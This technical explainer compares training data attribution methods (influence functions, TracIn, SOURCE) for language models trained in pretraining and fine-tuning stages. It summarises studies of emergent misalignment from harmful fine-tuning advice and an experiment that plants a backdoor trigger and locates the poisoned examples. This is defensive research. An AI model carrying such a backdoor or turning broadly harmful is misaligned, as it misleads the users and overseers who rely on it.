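# Why scoring training data at a single fine-tuned checkpoint misassigns credit between pretraining and fine-tuning

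## Influence scores and models trained in two stages

Training data attribution studies which training examples led a machine-learning model to behave as it does. Its methods usually give each training example an influence score, which estimates how some output of the model would change if that example had more or less weight in training. Researchers use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled data and choose what to train on. The classical methods assume that a model learns from one dataset in one run, but large language models learn in at least two stages from very different data. Researchers often compute the scores from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment of training), usually the last one. This can distort how the scores divide credit between pretraining and fine-tuning.

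### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which produces the fine-tuned model that people talk to. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, often changes between the two stages. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the loss covered every token during pretraining but only the assistant's tokens during fine-tuning.

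*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open model family in enough detail to compare the two stages. These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, and the step counts are tokens divided by batch size.

| | Pretraining | Instruction fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | web pages, academic PDFs, code | 2,152,112 prompts with answers |
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 3.4 billion |
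| Learning rate | 0.0003 at its peak | 0.00008 |
| Tokens per step | 4.2 million | about 1 million |
| Steps | about 1.4 million | about 3,400 (6,800 if the token count covers only one of the two passes) |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Fine-tuning takes a few thousand steps at roughly a quarter of the peak rate, after more than a million steps of pretraining. Other models also get far more pretraining than fine-tuning. The 1-billion-parameter model took 95,368 steps of pretraining and 1,679 of fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens after the base model was finished. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,081 million documents in pretraining and 1.7 million in all later training,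 or about 1,800 pretraining documents for each later one.

Real pipelines have more than two stages. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, which already included instruction data, and then on 50 billion tokens weighted towards long documents. The Instruct model also started from a sibling model already fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning, then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The two-stage description groups these steps into training before and after the base model. That is enough to show how credit gets misassigned, though the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is less clear than their names suggest.

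In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter assistant from the company Cohere, "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?" The assistant named Mount Everest, placed it in the Himalayas and gave its height as 29,029 feet. The height presumably came from web documents, while the habit of answering both halves of a question in full sentences, then stopping, presumably came from fine-tuning. But an instruction example may also mention Everest, and the web is full of questions with answers beneath them, so intuition isn't enough to determine how much each stage contributed. Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents and left out the fine-tuning data. This suited their research question, but it means their scores can't be used to divide credit between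 the two stages.

### The counterfactual and the influence-function formula

The prompt and response together form the query. To attribute it, one first picks an output function $f$, a number computed from the model, such as the log-probability of the Everest answer. The cleanest definition of influence is then a counterfactual: train again without the example and see how $f$ changes. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write this leave-one-out score as

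$$f(\theta^\star(D \setminus \{z\})) - f(\theta^\star(D)),$$

where $\theta^\star(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on dataset $D$ produces and $z$ is the example left out. For OLMo-2 that would mean some three billion pretraining runs.

Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. They come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation is short and worth following, because the trouble with two stages enters at its first line. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training set. If training has reached the minimum $\theta^\star$, the gradient of $J$ there is zero: the pulls of all the examples cancel. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum must satisfy

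$$\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0,$$

where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. Close to the old minimum, $\nabla J(\theta)$ is approximately $H(\theta - \theta^\star)$, where $H$ is the curvature or Hessian: how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. Solving for the shift gives $\theta - \theta^\star \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ turns a shift in parameters into a change in the output:

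$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

For a training set of $N$ examples, setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ corresponds to adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to $-1/N$ corresponds to removing the example.

From right to left, the formula starts with the example gradient, $\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$, which is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The inverse curvature, $H^{-1}$, rescales this push. The parameters move far in flat directions but barely move in steep ones, where even a small change would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data. The query gradient, $\nabla f(\theta^\star)$, converts the resulting shift into a change in the log-probability of the Everest answer. A web page scores high if its rescaled push makes this answer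 more likely.

Neural networks have many flat directions, and a perfectly flat one makes $H$ impossible to invert. Developers also stop training before the minimum, where some curvatures may be negative. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore use an approximation to $H$ that has no negative curvatures, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to it before inverting, which is called damping. Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and another 0.01. Without damping, inversion multiplies the example's push by 0.1 in the first direction and by 100 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factors become about 0.099 and 9, so damping barely changes the result in the steep direction but removes most of the amplification in the flat one. Damping also changes the question slightly, because the damped formula describes how the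 parameters would respond if a penalty kept them, and the model's predictions, near where training ended. Grosse and colleagues do not test how well that local response matches the training phenomena they ultimately care about.

The other obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature of each layer separately. It combines two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and then refits the curvature along each of the resulting directions. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the weights in one type of layer.

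### TracIn, and what one checkpoint leaves of it

TracIn starts from the training run instead of from a minimum. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reason that each time the optimiser uses an example $z$, the loss on the query $z'$ moves a little, so the influence of $z$ is the sum of those reductions. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. For a small step, the reduction is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Nobody wants to replay every step, so the practical version sums over $k$ saved checkpoints:

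$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z,\theta_{i}) \cdot \nabla L(z',\theta_{i}).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate around it. The formula has no curvature term. *Simfluence* (2023) describes the sum as an estimate of how much the query's loss would have fallen if the optimiser had taken a step on $z$ at each saved checkpoint.

With only the last checkpoint, the sum has one term. The learning rate is then the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking, so examples can be ranked by the dot product of the example gradient and the query gradient. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls this GradDot and notes that practitioners often settle for it because using several checkpoints takes too many resources. Up to sign, it is also the influence-function formula without the curvature.

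Scoring at a single checkpoint leaves out the history of training. Pruthi and colleagues tested the effect of this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it was feasible to approximate the influence of every training step. Scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the full trace than scores from the final checkpoint, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients had become small. On the image set CIFAR-10, early checkpoints ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while later ones ranked more mislabelled trucks there. Both experiments used small image classifiers trained in one stage, so they show that the choice of checkpoint matters, but not which way a language model's scores will err.

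TracIn and leave-one-out also score repeated examples differently. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies of an example may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. For example, many web pages presumably state the height of Everest. Removing any one of them should leave the model's answer intact, so each should get a leave-one-out score near zero, while TracIn spreads credit over them all. This difference explains some of the apparent disagreement over how much the web contributed.

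Two common modifications change what can be concluded from the scores. The first is cosine normalisation, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients so that only their directions count. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for selecting instruction data, does this because an answer's length affects the size of its gradient and would otherwise drive the ranking. Normalisation also prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. However, the normalised score no longer reflects how strongly an example changed the model's parameters.

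The other modification is to compute gradients only for the parameters of an adapter. An adapter freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters that did not exist during pretraining. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common type, these are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, restricts gradients this way whenever a user loads an adapter, which cuts the storage per example by orders of magnitude.

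### Checking scores against retraining

The standard test of a scoring method is the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK (2023)* introduced. To compute it, one trains a fresh model on each of many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. The predicted value of a model's output $f$ on a query is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the subsets correctly for every query.

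The test takes a lot of compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each. Repeated runs are needed because *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) and earlier work define the target as the expected output over the randomness of training, and one run is a noisy estimate of that. In *TRAK*'s image experiments, scores were lower with one model per subset than with an average over five.

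Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. EK-FAC influence functions, which use one checkpoint, scored 0.257. SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, which divides the run into a few segments, scored 0.387. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of training, scored 0.983. The single-checkpoint score is well above chance but far below the maximum, even in the easier case where all the scored data belongs to a single stage.

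### Where the formula stops applying

The derivation began by setting the gradient of $J$ to zero at the final parameters. For a model trained on web documents $D_1$ and then on instruction examples $D_2$, it isn't clear what $J$ should contain. Bae and colleagues consider including both datasets. The formula then assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the two together, as if the model had trained on both at once. The parameters probably aren't optimal for both, because the last few thousand steps used only $D_2$ and may have moved them away from values that suited $D_1$, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

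Leaving $D_1$ out of $J$ doesn't make the scores comparable. The formula can still produce a score for a web page about Everest, but that score now estimates the effect of adding the page to the fine-tuning data. Pruthi and colleagues allow a similar reading of TracIn. They write that it is legitimate to score an example that was never in the training set, provided one remembers that the example had no part in producing the checkpoints. A gradient product computed only at the fine-tuned checkpoint gives the effect of training the fine-tuned model for one more step on the page.

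The original question was how removing a page from pretraining would affect the final model. Removing it changes the base model slightly, so fine-tuning starts from a slightly different place, and its steps may preserve the difference, shrink it or erase it. A single-checkpoint score doesn't account for this effect of fine-tuning. Some researchers respond with a stage-by-stage formula that follows the difference through fine-tuning, while others hold that the final model is the right thing to explain and accept that this changes the question. Grosse and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing only pretrained models. Their paper and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, both identify fine-tuning as future work.

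### Ranking within a stage, comparing across stages

How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Someone who wants to know which web pages mattered most for the Everest answer needs only the order of the pages, and that order doesn't change if the method shrinks every page's score by the same factor. Rankings can still be wrong for other reasons. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can score high because it shares some incidental feature with the query, and that evaluations on pretraining data have not explicitly checked for this. For example, a page might rank high because it quotes heights in feet. This ranking problem would also arise in a model trained in one stage.

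A factor common to all pretraining scores cancels when pretraining documents are compared with each other, but not in a cross-stage comparison with fine-tuning examples. Suppose the true effects behind the Everest answer total 80 units for web documents and 20 for instruction examples. A method that ranks perfectly within each stage but shrinks every web document's score tenfold would report 8 and 20, reducing the web documents' share from 80 per cent to 29. Ranking the web documents would not reveal the error, and neither would a linear datamodeling score computed on subsets of them. That score is a rank correlation, which, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes, ignores whether the predicted effects have the right magnitude. Subsets that mix the two kinds of data could catch some of the error, but each subset would require its own pretraining run.

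The imbalance in numbers also complicates the comparison. OLMo-2 has 1,800 pretraining documents for every fine-tuning example, so an average fine-tuning example could have a thousand times the influence of an average document and the documents would still have more influence in total. "Mostly fine-tuning" can therefore be true per example but not in total. People usually look only at the top of a merged list of influence scores, which shows neither the average nor the total for each stage.

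## The case for scoring at the fine-tuned checkpoint alone

One response to these problems is to keep scoring at the fine-tuned checkpoint but use the scores to answer a different question. Practical reasons support this, but the best argument is about what anyone can learn from a finished model.

### Access and cost

People use the fine-tuned model, so if an assistant gives dangerous advice, the fine-tuned model is the one to explain. Outsiders often have access to little else. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, give the example of data providers who want payment for their contribution to a commercial model that someone else trained. Quirke and colleagues treat only the final checkpoint as accessible even for open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen, so researchers can use methods that need intermediate checkpoints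 only on fine-tuning they run themselves. The developers of both families do publish many base models, so an outsider may have the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, but none in between. Fully open releases don't fill all the gaps either. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that calculating an example's contribution exactly requires the parameters at every training step, while public releases usually include only a few checkpoints.

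Scoring at one checkpoint also takes the least compute, though still a substantial amount. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to score a dataset at a finished checkpoint takes one or two extra passes over the training set, which often require more compute than the fine-tuning did. TracIn with ten checkpoints needs ten passes just to compute the gradients.

Using the full training history doesn't guarantee better scores. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, to the whole training run of an 86-million-parameter model. The calculation overflowed, and after that was fixed, the linear datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22.

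### Sensitivity instead of contribution

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, sort attribution problems by what the researcher has access to. A researcher with the training algorithm can retrain on different subsets of the data, and the scores describe the algorithm. A researcher with saved checkpoints can trace each example's effect through one particular run. A researcher with only the final model cannot determine what an example contributed during training. For that case, they instead ask how sensitive the model is to the example, meaning how it would change if it trained a little more with or without it.

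Scoring at the fine-tuned checkpoint alone can be preferable even when retraining is possible, because retraining produces other models. Someone debugging a deployed assistant wants to know about that assistant rather than the average of the models its developers might have trained. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of individual blocks of training data from one run predicted the effects of retraining on that run, but barely agreed with rankings of the same blocks from runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser (rank correlation of at most 0.09). Zhang and colleagues note a related flaw in the linear datamodeling score, which cannot evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint.

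To measure sensitivity, Wei and colleagues propose further training. They copy the final model, continue training one copy on the full dataset $D$ and another on $D$ without the example $z$, and compare the outputs. The score is

$$S_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\, f(\theta + \Delta(D \setminus \{z\}, \xi)) - f(\theta + \Delta(D, \xi)) \,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the final parameters, $\Delta$ for the change that further training makes to them, and $\xi$ for the random order of the examples. If $f$ is the loss on the query, a positive score means that the loss is higher without $z$, so $z$ helps.

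The formula corrects for two things. The first is non-convergence. The final model usually isn't at a minimum, so further training changes it even when no data is left out. Suppose the loss on a query is 2.00, and further training lowers it to 1.90 with all the data but only to 1.93 without $z$. Leaving out $z$ appears to reduce the loss by 0.07 if we compare the result with the original model, so the formula compares it with the model trained further on all the data, which shows that leaving out $z$ raises the loss by 0.03. The second is randomness in the order of training examples. If a different order can move the loss by 0.05, a single pair of runs could easily hide an effect of 0.03, so the score averages over many orders.

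The usual gradient scores then turn out to be approximations of further training. Let $R$ be the total loss on $D$. For short further training, one can treat $R$ as a straight line around $\theta$ and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$ that keeps the change small. The best change is then $\Delta(D) = -\nabla R(\theta)/\lambda$. Leaving out $z$ takes $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ out of the gradient, so the two copies end up $\nabla L(z,\theta)/\lambda$ apart, and their outputs differ by about

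$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

This is GradDot up to a constant. If the approximation keeps the curvature, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $1/\lambda$, and the result is the damped influence function, with the penalty as the damping.

Both derivations assume that further training is short, but they don't require $\theta$ to be a minimum, which was the assumption that two-stage training broke. If $\theta$ isn't a minimum, the version with curvature has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the loss on $z$ and on how far the model moves when it trains further on all the data. Existing methods drop this term, as do Wei and colleagues in their main experiments.

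*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another defence. It proves, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate differentiation through the whole training run if training goes on long enough, even when the loss isn't convex. This suggests that the last checkpoint is sometimes enough to estimate an example's effect over the whole run. However, the proof assumes that every batch is drawn from the same dataset in the same way, which isn't the case when pretraining web pages are dropped at the start of fine-tuning.

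### How well the scores match further training

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient methods against further training on six datasets. Four were tabular, with two small regression sets (concrete strength and energy efficiency) and two larger classification sets (FICO and Folktables). The other two were the image set CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, on which they fine-tuned the language model BERT. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and repeated each run with 100 random orders. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours, so further training can serve as a reference for checking methods that need less compute, but it is impractical for a large model.

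They compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree up to scale. GradDot's scores were at first among the most similar to those from further training, but the similarity fell as training continued. For influence functions that use an iterative method to solve for the inverse curvature, the similarity held steady or rose, though it never reached the first-order methods' best. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA, one of these iterative methods, on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and worse on the other three datasets. DataInf, which was designed to include curvature, gave almost the same scores as GradDot, with a similarity typically above 0.95.

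All the methods did much worse on images and text. Wei and colleagues concede that the scores there may not resemble further training at all. With BERT, nearly all of the 50 left-out examples had almost no effect, and one or two had a clear effect. BERT is also the only model in the comparison that was pretrained and then fine-tuned, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of model this report is about.

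Further training does seem to measure something useful. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the examples under test, the further-training scores separated flipped from unflipped examples with an AUC of 0.995 for BERT on SST-2, 0.758 on FICO and 0.627 on Folktables, where 0.5 is chance. The separation was almost perfect for BERT, even though the scores that take less compute approximate the further-training scores poorly.

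On the two regression sets, the gradient scores had almost no correlation with the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch. A defender of the final-model position can accept this, because the scores were never meant to predict retraining. But it means sensitivity can't serve as a low-compute substitute for contribution, even for a small network trained in one stage. *MathaMAGICal* found the same weakness in a 152-million-parameter language model. Tracing through windows of 100 training steps scored 0.86 to 0.99 at predicting the results of retraining those windows, while a gradient product at a single checkpoint scored close to zero.

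### Harmful advice, a success within fine-tuning

The final checkpoint does better when the question concerns only the fine-tuning data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI tried to find out which harmful examples were most responsible for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on other subjects.

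One study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and separately on bad advice about cars and education. Each model then answered 44 unrelated or loosely related questions ten times each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. The query gradient weighted each answer by how far its rating was from the average for that question. This picks out what distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, rather than what all the answers share, such as being in English. The study computed all gradients at the last checkpoint, for the adapter's parameters only, and scored examples by cosine similarity or with EK-FAC.

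The scores were tested by removing data and fine-tuning again, with 12 runs per condition (four initialisations, each with three data orders). These are the results for career advice. WildGuard is a separate classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Training data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
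| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores were also predictive in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the ranked data, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential lowered it by about 20. Misalignment declined unevenly between them, but across the whole range. WildGuard's ratings also produced a gradient, though mostly a shallower one.

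The most interesting comparison used an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest left the models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's choices. An example's harmfulness is therefore not the same as its effect on the model, and the gradients contain some information about that effect.

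Paulo and colleagues computed the scores with the same questions they used to measure misalignment, but got similar results using only half of them. Repeating the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant also changed little. However, the scores may partly rank examples by how strongly they teach the model anything, which would explain part of the result. Models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice in the original domain slightly less than 80 per cent of the time instead of about 95.

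EK-FAC was only slightly better than cosine similarity. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that simple first-order approximations match or beat standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster. Success on this task may not carry over to other behaviours, since *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no attribution method beat random removal on most of the behaviours it tested.

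### Several questions at one checkpoint

Scoring at the final checkpoint still leaves open what to measure there. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score depends on the choice of behaviour to explain, change to make to the training example, and process by which the model responds to that change. Two methods can disagree because one is inaccurate or because they measure different things.

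To separate the two, they used regularised logistic regression on the clothing images of FashionMNIST, because this model is simple enough for accurate reference calculations. They repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network. The numbers below are rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) between the rankings that two choices produce, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

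| Choices compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the query, or margin over the nearest wrong answer | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Loss on the query, or raw score of the right answer | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| One training step, or five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step, or inverse curvature | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row matters most here. Taking one step on an example and re-optimising the model with slightly more weight on that example produce almost unrelated rankings, even though they sound like versions of the same experiment. This helps explain the pattern Wei and colleagues found. GradDot describes the first moments of further training, while influence functions describe where the model would eventually settle, so which one looks accurate depends on when the comparison is made. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. With too little, the effect may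 be too small to measure, and with too much, the result no longer describes the original model.

The choice of behaviour matters just as much in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on science questions, giving some examples a wrong answer and others a mismatched explanation. Scores based on the answer token identified the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores based on the loss over the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for mismatched explanations, reaching 0.596 with a gradient product, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

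Another of their experiments is evidence against scoring at the final checkpoint alone, even within fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model give a wrong answer in certain contexts, and tried to find the 500 poisoned examples among 5,000. When they traced the answer token's score back to the training data, TracIn, which adds up gradient products along the training run, reached an average precision of 0.872. The one-step gradient product at the final checkpoint reached 0.221, not far above the 0.105 of random selection. Removing the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9 to 5.3 per cent, whereas removing the gradient product's top tenth left it near its original level. A likely reason is that the model had already learned the poisoned examples by the end of training, so their gradients had shrunk.

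### Sensitivity to a pretraining document

The same saturation makes the scores hard to interpret for pretraining documents. The assistant already gives the height of Everest with confidence, so training again on a web page that states it would change almost nothing, and the page's sensitivity score would be close to zero. Yet this page and others like it are presumably the reason the assistant gives the right height. Training on a page published last week with a newly surveyed height could change the answer a lot, although that page contributed nothing to the current model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the converse point that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

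Saturation can also shrink the scores of fine-tuning examples, as the backdoor experiment suggests, so it doesn't alone determine which stage gets too much credit. But because of saturation, the ratio of the two stages' sensitivity scores isn't the ratio of their contributions. The earlier scores of 8 for web documents and 20 for instruction examples, read as sensitivities, mean only that the finished model would respond more to further training on the instruction examples. That helps in choosing what to train on next, but not in determining where the Everest answer came from.

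The harmful-advice study can't fill this gap. Paulo and colleagues mention that emergent misalignment may occur because the bad advice activates a harmful persona that the model learned in earlier training. If so, much of the credit belongs to documents they never scored. All their Olmo runs started from the same model, so comparing the runs could not reveal what earlier training contributed.

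## The case for following training through both stages

Removing a web page about Everest from the pretraining data changes the base model slightly, and fine-tuning then acts on that change. A score for the page's contribution has to account for both. Unrolled differentiation does this by treating a training run as one long calculation and differentiating through every step. Quirke and colleagues advise practitioners to use whichever method comes closest to full unrolling within their time and compute.

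### How a change passes through later steps

Start with plain gradient descent. At step $k$ the optimiser computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla J_k(\theta_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the average loss on that step's batch of examples and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Now shift $\theta_k$ by a small amount $\Delta_k$ and run the same step on the same batch. The gradient at the shifted point differs from the original gradient by about $H_k \Delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the curvature of $J_k$. After the step, the shift has become

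$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

Each later training step multiplies the shift by the identity minus the learning rate times the curvature at that step. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step keeps 70 per cent of the shift in a direction with curvature 3, so about 3 per cent remains after ten steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, each step keeps 99.9 per cent, and 99 per cent remains after ten. The shift nearly disappears in the first direction because the steep loss pulls the parameters to the same low point wherever they start. The loss in the second direction is so flat that the parameters mostly stay where they are.

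A training example causes such a shift whenever the optimiser uses it. If the batch at step $k$ contains $z$, giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $-\epsilon\,(\eta_k/B)\,g_k$ to the update, where $B$ is the batch size and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at that moment. Later steps carry this push forward, so the total effect on the final parameters $\theta_T$ is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k,$$

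with one term for each step that used $z$. Multiplying by the query gradient at the final checkpoint gives the influence score.

This derivation doesn't require the final parameters to minimize any loss, and the steps after $k$ can use different data or even a different loss. Fine-tuning contributes the last few thousand factors in the product. TracIn has no such product, so it credits an example even for a change that later steps undo.

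The factors matter even within one stage. HYDRA, an earlier method, follows the training run but sets every curvature to zero, so each push survives in full. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.16 for HYDRA, lower than the 0.30 for EK-FAC influence functions, which use only the final checkpoint.

The drawback of exact unrolling is that it needs the parameters from every training step. When Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024, the largest model on which they knew it had been used had 300,000 parameters.

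### How SOURCE condenses the run into segments

SOURCE, their alternative, divides the run into a few segments and summarises each one. It assumes that within a segment the curvature and the example's gradient vary around fixed averages, $H$ and $\bar g$, and that their values at different steps are independent. It also replaces the changing learning rate with its average, $\eta$. A segment of $K$ steps then multiplies an earlier shift by

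$$(I - \eta H)^K \approx \exp(-\eta K H).$$

One can compute the matrix exponential separately for each direction of curvature. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it is the number $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$.

The other quantity to work out is the push that an example gives during its own segment. With $N$ examples in the dataset, a batch of $B$ contains a given example $B/N$ times on average. A push early in the segment has many steps left in which to shrink, and a late one has few. Adding up the expected pushes gives a geometric series, whose sum in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is approximately

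$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\,\bar g.$$

In steep directions the fraction approaches $1/\sigma$, the inverse curvature used in the ordinary influence function. In flat directions it levels off at $\eta K$. Bae and colleagues point out that $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ behaves similarly if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The damped influence function therefore approximates SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping constant, which researchers otherwise tune by hand, reflects the learning rate and the number of training steps.

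For a model trained in two stages, the natural choice is one segment per stage. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for pretraining and fine-tuning, and write $R = (I - e^{-\eta K H})H^{-1}$ for the rescaling within a stage. The score of a fine-tuning example $x$ uses only the fine-tuning segment:

$$I_f(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N_2}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top R_2\,\bar g_2(x).$$

The score of a pretraining document $z$ uses the pretraining segment's term, which then has to pass through fine-tuning:

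$$I_f(z) \approx -\frac{1}{N_1}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top e^{-\eta_2 K_2 H_2}\,R_1\,\bar g_1(z).$$

The exponential in the middle is the retention factor, the share of a pretraining change in each direction that survives fine-tuning. The formula averages over the times when the model could have seen the document during pretraining, so the actual time isn't needed.

### How much survives fine-tuning

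The retention factor depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and on the product of learning rate and number of steps. The table gives the factor for two values of that product.

| Fine-tuning curvature | Retained when rate × steps = 1 | Retained when rate × steps = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 5% | practically nothing |

The same fine-tuning run can preserve a change from pretraining almost perfectly in one direction and erase it in another, so no single number describes how much of pretraining survives. Crediting the Everest answer to a single point in training is therefore too simple. The height of the mountain plausibly lies along directions that few instruction examples depend on, where the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat, so the web pages that taught it would keep most of their influence. Habits of phrasing plausibly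 lie along directions that almost every instruction example constrains, so the pages that taught a style of answering would lose most of theirs.

The formula also links the two stages, because the rescaling for fine-tuning examples contains one minus the retention factor. This quantity is the share of the distance to its own minimum that fine-tuning has covered. In a direction that retains 5 per cent of the earlier change, fine-tuning has covered 95 per cent of the distance. An undamped influence function fitted to the fine-tuning data is based on the assumption that fine-tuning has reached the minimum. Taken literally, this implies that retention is zero and that no pretraining document has any influence.

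The learning rate and step count alone don't determine retention when a model is trained with an optimiser such as Adam, as language models usually are. These optimisers rescale the step for each parameter and can enlarge it greatly where gradients are small. Bae and colleagues' formula for such optimisers accounts for this by multiplying the curvature by the rescaling inside the exponential. Olmo 3's instruction fine-tuning, for example, took about 3,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.00008. The product of about 0.27 suggests that most changes survive, but this calculation holds only for plain gradient descent.

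### Four substitutions at a single checkpoint

A single-checkpoint score applies one formula to both kinds of data:

$$-\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\cdot,\theta_T).$$

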